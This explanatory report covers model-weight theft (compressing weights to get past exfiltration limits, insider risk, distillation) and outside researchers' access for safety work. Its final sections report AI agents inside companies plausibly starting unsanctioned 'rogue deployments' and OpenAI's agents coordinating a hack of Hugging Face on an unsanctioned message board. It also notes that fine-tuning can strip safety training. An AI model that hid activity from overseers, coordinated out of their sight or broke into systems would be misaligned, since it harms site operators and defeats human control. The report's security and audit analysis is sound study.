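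The result was less impressive for a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, whose score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent when they compressed it to a seventh of its size. They gave this model only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't quite fair. They extrapolated their figures of a hundredfold compression and more from how closely the compressed parameters of bigger models matched the originals, and didn't test what those models could still do. Still, compressing a model sevenfold, even with a noticeable loss of ability, would cancel the protection that comes from its file being four times as large.

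Brown and colleagues also tested some defences. Training a model so that its weights are harder to compress raised the difficulty by only 3 to 10 percent. A hidden mark in the weights worked better. It can record where and when a copy was made, which helps investigators trace a theft but doesn't undo it. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

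### Access and insiders

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including stolen credentials, compromised suppliers and bribed employees. The size of the file affects the final step of a theft, copying the weights out, but does little to make the earlier steps harder.

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some thought a developer couldn't secure its weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If, for illustration, each authorised person had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak would be 0.2 percent with 20 people and 18 percent with 2,000. A difference like that probably matters more than a fourfold change in file size. Size did little to protect LLaMA,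 which Meta had sent to outside researchers before it leaked.

At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. The company's 2025 standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, employees working under a state's control or the most capable state attackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years.

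Breaking in has also become cheaper since then, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attacks on a simulated company network suggest, though the model had extra starting access. This makes limits on outgoing data more valuable, because they can still work after an intruder gets past the other defences. The size of the file also matters more than it did when breaking in was the hardest part.

### What stolen weights are worth

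According to RAND, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that cost and escapes the developer's monitoring and safeguards. To use the model, the thief needs only chips to run it and knowledge of its design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

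A smaller model further lowers the cost of running a stolen copy. At $4 per chip-hour, the two H100s that hold Chinchilla cost $192 a day, and the seven that hold Gopher cost $672. Anyone capable of robbing a leading AI company could probably afford either. The difference matters more if the thief wants to run thousands of copies or passes the model on to people with less money.

Costly reasoning works in the other direction. A thief, like someone who downloads an open model, still has to pay for the computation, so Ord expects theft to become less attractive if developers use 100 times as much of it on each task. Let T be the cost of training and I the owner's yearly cost of running the model before the increase. Suppose a thief handles a fraction f of the owner's volume of tasks, and each task takes m times as much computation as before. Over a year, the theft saves this share of what it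 would cost to train the model and run it at that volume:

T ÷ (T + fmI).

If T and I are equal, as Erdil's argument about balanced spending suggests, the results are:

| Thief's use of the model | f | m | Share of the cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's full volume, ordinary answers | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Owner's full volume, long reasoning | 1 | 100 | 1 percent |
| One ten-thousandth of the volume, long reasoning | 0.0001 | 100 | 99 percent |

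The last row is Ord's exception for people who need excellent results on only a few dangerous tasks. A thief with that aim saves nearly the whole cost, however expensive the reasoning is, and can choose from more models worth stealing.

The formula counts only the money that theft saves, so it understates the value of theft to anyone who couldn't have built the model at any price. High running costs might deter a small criminal group, but a government that already owns large data centres could pay them, and so falls under Kidd's exception for the very rich. The most capable governments are also the attackers that security standards are least able to stop. If reasoning stays much cheaper than human labour, even running a stolen model at large scale might be profitable.

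For many criminals, the bigger reason not to steal a model is that they can soon download a similar one, as the five-month gap between Mythos Preview and its open Chinese rival suggests. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that new techniques are rapidly moving large systems' abilities into compact models that run on consumer devices. Where that is true, stealing the weights gives a thief only a few months' head start. That is too little to justify a difficult crime, unless the thief is a state competing with the developer or someone planning an attack that defenders would be ready for a few months later.

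### Copying a model through its answers

People can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. RAND separately lists two such methods, distillation and extraction. In extraction, the copier tries to work out the parameters themselves from the model's answers.

Extraction has succeeded only on a small scale. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered all the parameters of a very simple classifier and the exact final layer of a language model. Chinchilla's parameters contain 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so if each token reveals 3 bits of information, even a perfect method would need some 370 billion tokens to recover the whole model. Compression might reduce that number, but nobody has shown how. A model a quarter as large would need a quarter as many tokens, so smaller models are also easier to extract, at least in principle.

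Distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers, doesn't depend on the size of the original's file. The copier chooses the new model's size. Stanford's Alpaca needed only 52,000 examples. Limits on outgoing data don't help much, because the answers are what the company sells. Developers instead have to look for suspicious accounts and restrict how much each one can collect. The copy is usually much worse than the original, as Brown and colleagues note, whereas stolen weights give the thief the original itself.

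The known cases from 2026, in which Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts, seem to be distillation. RAND mentions older leaks of weights, from LLaMA in 2023 and, arguably, from a model by the French company Mistral in January 2024. The lack of a newer public case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model's weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

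## What smaller models gave safety researchers outside the labs

If good models became small and cheap, safety researchers at universities and non-profits might be able to study systems close to the best ones on a university's budget. They would need affordable hardware and legal access to the models' weights, and DeepMind's 2022 result helped only with the hardware.

### How much memory the research takes

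Running a model takes at least enough memory to hold its parameters. Fine-tuning, which safety researchers use to add or remove a behaviour and study the effects, takes much more.

| Parameters | Running at 16 bits | Running at 4 bits | Fine-tuning every parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 350 GB | 88 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 41 billion (GPT-3's loss under the corrected formula) | 82 GB | 21 GB | 656 GB |
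| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 112 GB |

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so fine-tuning a model of GPT-3's size takes at least 35 chips. Fine-tuning a compute-optimal model with the same loss takes nine. At $4 per chip-hour, the cost falls from $140 an hour to $36.

The last column uses the count in *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory during training. For each parameter, the program stores the parameter itself (2 bytes), the direction in which to adjust it (2 bytes), a more precise copy (4 bytes) and two running averages that steady the adjustments (8 bytes). These add up to 16 bytes, compared with 2 for running the model. The program must also keep the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. This is why the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, whose weights take up only 3 gigabytes, couldn't be trained on a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory.

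Researchers can avoid most of this cost by freezing the model and training a small add-on, or adapter. Where a layer would multiply its input X by a matrix of parameters W, the program computes

XW + sXL₁L₂,

where s is a fixed number and only L₁ and L₂ change during training. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million parameters. An adapter of rank 16, in which L₁ has 16 columns and L₂ has 16 rows, has about 262,000, or 0.4 percent as many. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, also stored the frozen model at 4 bits per parameter. This cut the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on one professional chip. They used the method to fine-tune more than 1,000 models. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured 43 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about 8 for the smallest version.

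Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality when they used adapters instead of ordinary fine-tuning, but adapters don't work equally well for everything. *QATFactory* (2026) used them to repair a 9-billion-parameter model after compression. The adapters cut memory use by a factor of 2.9, but the result was worse than adjusting every parameter, and larger adapters didn't close the gap.

Recording what happens inside a model is expensive in a different way. Chinchilla has 80 layers, and each represents a token as 8,192 numbers. Saving every layer's output at two bytes per number takes

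80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token,

or 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens of text that would itself take up about 4 megabytes. Gopher has the same number of layers but is twice as wide, so its records would be twice as large. Researchers usually save only the layers they are interested in, but they still need the weights to do so.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing models

OpenAI began to hold back weights in 2019, when it published only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. As *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) points out, OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. OpenAI later released the full GPT-2 but offered GPT-3 only through an interface on its own servers.

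EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group of people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Stella Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that its founders felt withholding such models stifled research on their capabilities, limitations and biases. Co-founder Connor Leahy expected convincing machine-written text to become cheap whatever the group did. He told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that the group's biggest influence would be to give academics and others with few resources a chance to study the technology.

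EleutherAI explained its reasoning in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It argued that the first transformative AI might be little more than a scaled-up transformer, so research on existing transformers could apply to it directly. Some of that research requires the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. Because GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe, EleutherAI thought researchers could safely study models of its size before more dangerous ones arrived. But it said it wouldn't release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

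EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI did more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed that building such a model was simple for anyone with money. This was roughly right about rich companies such as DeepMind, but keeping the weights private did delay everyone else, who waited about two years for a comparable model. EleutherAI's answer was that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would do nearly all the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. The 2026 attacks by criminals using cheap open models count somewhat against that assumption.

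In early 2022, the largest open language model was EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. OPT-175B and BLOOM followed within months. Both were as large as GPT-3, so a university needed five 80-gigabyte chips to load either at 16-bit precision. Outside researchers first benefited from DeepMind's work on smaller models in 2023, when Meta gave them LLaMA.

### Experiments that need more than a finished model

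Some questions about how a model learns can't be answered from its final weights. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published 16 models for studying such questions. There are two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one trained on a public collection of text and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. The eight models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. The team saved each model at 154 points during training, so anyone can check what text a model had been trained on by a given point and what it could do.

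One study tested whether the wording of the training text causes gender bias. The researchers repeated the last 7 percent of training for four language models of different sizes, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They measured how often each model preferred the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation. The preference weakened in all four models and reversed in the one with 6.9 billion parameters. Because everything else stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the change. Results on another test of bias were noisier, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the test was responsible.

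Small models make this kind of experiment affordable. Repeating the last 21 billion tokens of training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 8.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $2,000 on H100s at half their rated speed. For a model of GPT-3's size, it would cost about $50,000.

The team also tested whether models memorise more of the text they read late in training. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread through training as if they occurred at random at a constant rate. Placing private text early therefore doesn't stop a model from memorising it. Biderman and colleagues still suggest placing it early, because the developer can then discover any memorisation before paying for the rest of the run.

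Their other study shows a risk of relying on small models. They compared how accurately the models answered questions with how often the relevant words had appeared in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a link emerged about 45 percent of the way through training, but it was largely absent from the smaller models. A researcher who could afford only a 1-billion-parameter model would have missed it, and nobody can rule out other effects that first appear well above 12 billion parameters.

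### Whether a smaller model is easier to interpret

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers mean. They look for features, which are patterns in those numbers that represent something, such as a language or a topic. A model that can do the same things with fewer parameters leaves researchers less to examine, so it might seem easier to understand.

Ryan Kidd doubted this in his January 2025 forum post because a smaller model of equal ability may pack more features into each part. A model can represent more features than it has numbers for each token by letting the features' patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. The more the patterns overlap, the harder the features are to tell apart. If, for example, Gopher and Chinchilla each represented a million features, Gopher would have about 61 features per number, since it has 16,384 numbers per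 token in each layer. Chinchilla has half as many numbers, so it would have about 122 features per number.

The smaller model may not have as many features, though. Small new models recall fewer facts than the large old models they match at mathematics, so they may store less. Smaller models are clearly cheaper to examine, but it isn't known whether they are easier to understand.

### Sharing a model too large for a university

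Many interpretability researchers kept studying weaker models after more capable open ones became available. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers and noted the best open model each one used. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on the MMLU exam questions. Guessing gives 25 percent, and Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in 2022. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and hardware difficulties helped keep researchers from using more capable models. Researchers may also have kept to small models out of habit, since these are quicker to experiment on and easier to compare with earlier work.

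A well-equipped university lab could work with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Beyond that, researchers have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experiments to the split. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fills eleven H100s at 16-bit precision, and renting them would cost about $1,060 a day. Most experiments use the model only briefly, so a group that rents its own copy pays mainly for idle chips. If twenty groups shared the model, each would pay about $53 a day.

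The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation helps fund, keeps large open models loaded on a shared computing cluster. Researchers write experiments on an ordinary computer with a free program called NNsight. For example, the code might feed Llama 3.1 the words "The truth is the" and force three particular neurons in one layer to a high value, which makes the model produce the opposite of what it otherwise would. NNsight sends the code to the cluster as a list of operations. NDIF inserts these operations into the model's computation and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. The experiments don't alter the shared copy of the model, so many people can use it at once.

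Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal values and observe how its answer changes. Sending the work to NDIF added a roughly constant delay whatever the model's size. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, using NDIF was faster than running the experiment on a dedicated machine. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary use but much slower for this experiment, because it had to send the internal values to the researcher's computer and back.

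NDIF solves the hardware problem only for open models. It can't offer GPT or Claude unless their owners agree. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could run the same system on their own servers without releasing the parameters, and urge them to do so.

### What an auditor can learn from answers alone

Companies let outsiders put questions to their closed models, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough to judge whether a model is safe. Auditors can find harmful answers this way, but they can't rule them out, because a model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try.

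An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and use that to guide the search for prompts that produce one. They can also alter the model's internal activations directly, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger with text. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the developer's safety training has hidden, and researchers in several studies have undone that training almost completely with a small number of examples.

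Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers for conservative and liberal users. Comparing answers can show only that the model treated users alike in the cases tested. With access to the model's internal values, the auditor can try to train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably isn't using that information at all. But a weak classifier could miss something the model uses, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

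They also want auditors to see documents, training data and the results of a company's own tests. An auditor who knows what the company has already tried can avoid repeating it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on asking a system questions and studying its answers, which shows how the actual system behaves, works for any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It argues that every audit should have at least this much access, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Google had gone further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, by claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

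Companies have serious reasons to keep the weights to themselves. A leak could give competitors trade secrets and criminals a model without safeguards, and nobody could undo it. Sending weights to dozens of universities would also conflict with RAND's advice to limit how many copies exist and how many people can access them.

An auditor can examine a model's weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that run an auditor's code on the company's servers, much as NDIF does for open models. The interfaces would need careful design, because some internal results could let a user reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues also suggest legal duties like those of financial auditors, and secure rooms at the company's offices. In-person inspection already happens at nuclear sites, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its more than 300 inspectors. Under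 any of these arrangements the company would probably supply the chips, so an auditor's access would depend on the company's willingness or the law, and hardly at all on the model's size.

### Access in 2026

Recent papers on fine-tuning suggest which models researchers with a modest budget can use. *AQLoRA* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter version's weights are too large at 16 bits for a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but at 4 bits researchers can fine-tune it in about 12 to 14 gigabytes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) fits a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into about 18 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room on an 80-gigabyte chip. While it loads, the model needs about 80 gigabytes of disk space and ordinary memory, because the computer has to convert the 16-bit file first.

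The size needed for a given test score has fallen so fast that these models are probably better than Chinchilla at most tasks. In that sense the hope came true. But the best open models are out of reach again. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs at least ten H100s to run, and fine-tuning all 1.6 trillion of its parameters would take about 320, costing about $31,000 a day.

Findings on open models sometimes carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's weights to find a harmful prompt, then trying it on the closed model. This is good evidence that the models shared some weaknesses. Researchers could check it by typing in the prompt, which isn't possible for a claim about a closed model's internal features. To study an ability, outsiders may only need to wait for open models to catch up,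 since one matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits about five months later. But during those months, they couldn't study a safety problem that appeared first in the strongest closed models unless the companies gave them access.

A few evaluators now get more access than the public does. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, had a wider arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It worked with each company's most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and was told how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

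This gave METR much of the background information that Casper and colleagues had asked for. METR's summary of the terms mentions access to models, reasoning and company information, but not to weights. The companies couldn't veto the public report, although some had held that power over earlier evaluations. Each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. Each could also remove non-public details, and METR marked a removal only if it judged the missing detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such decisions.

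In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved, and METR published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them said he had been told it was over how he communicated with METR. The company said the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".
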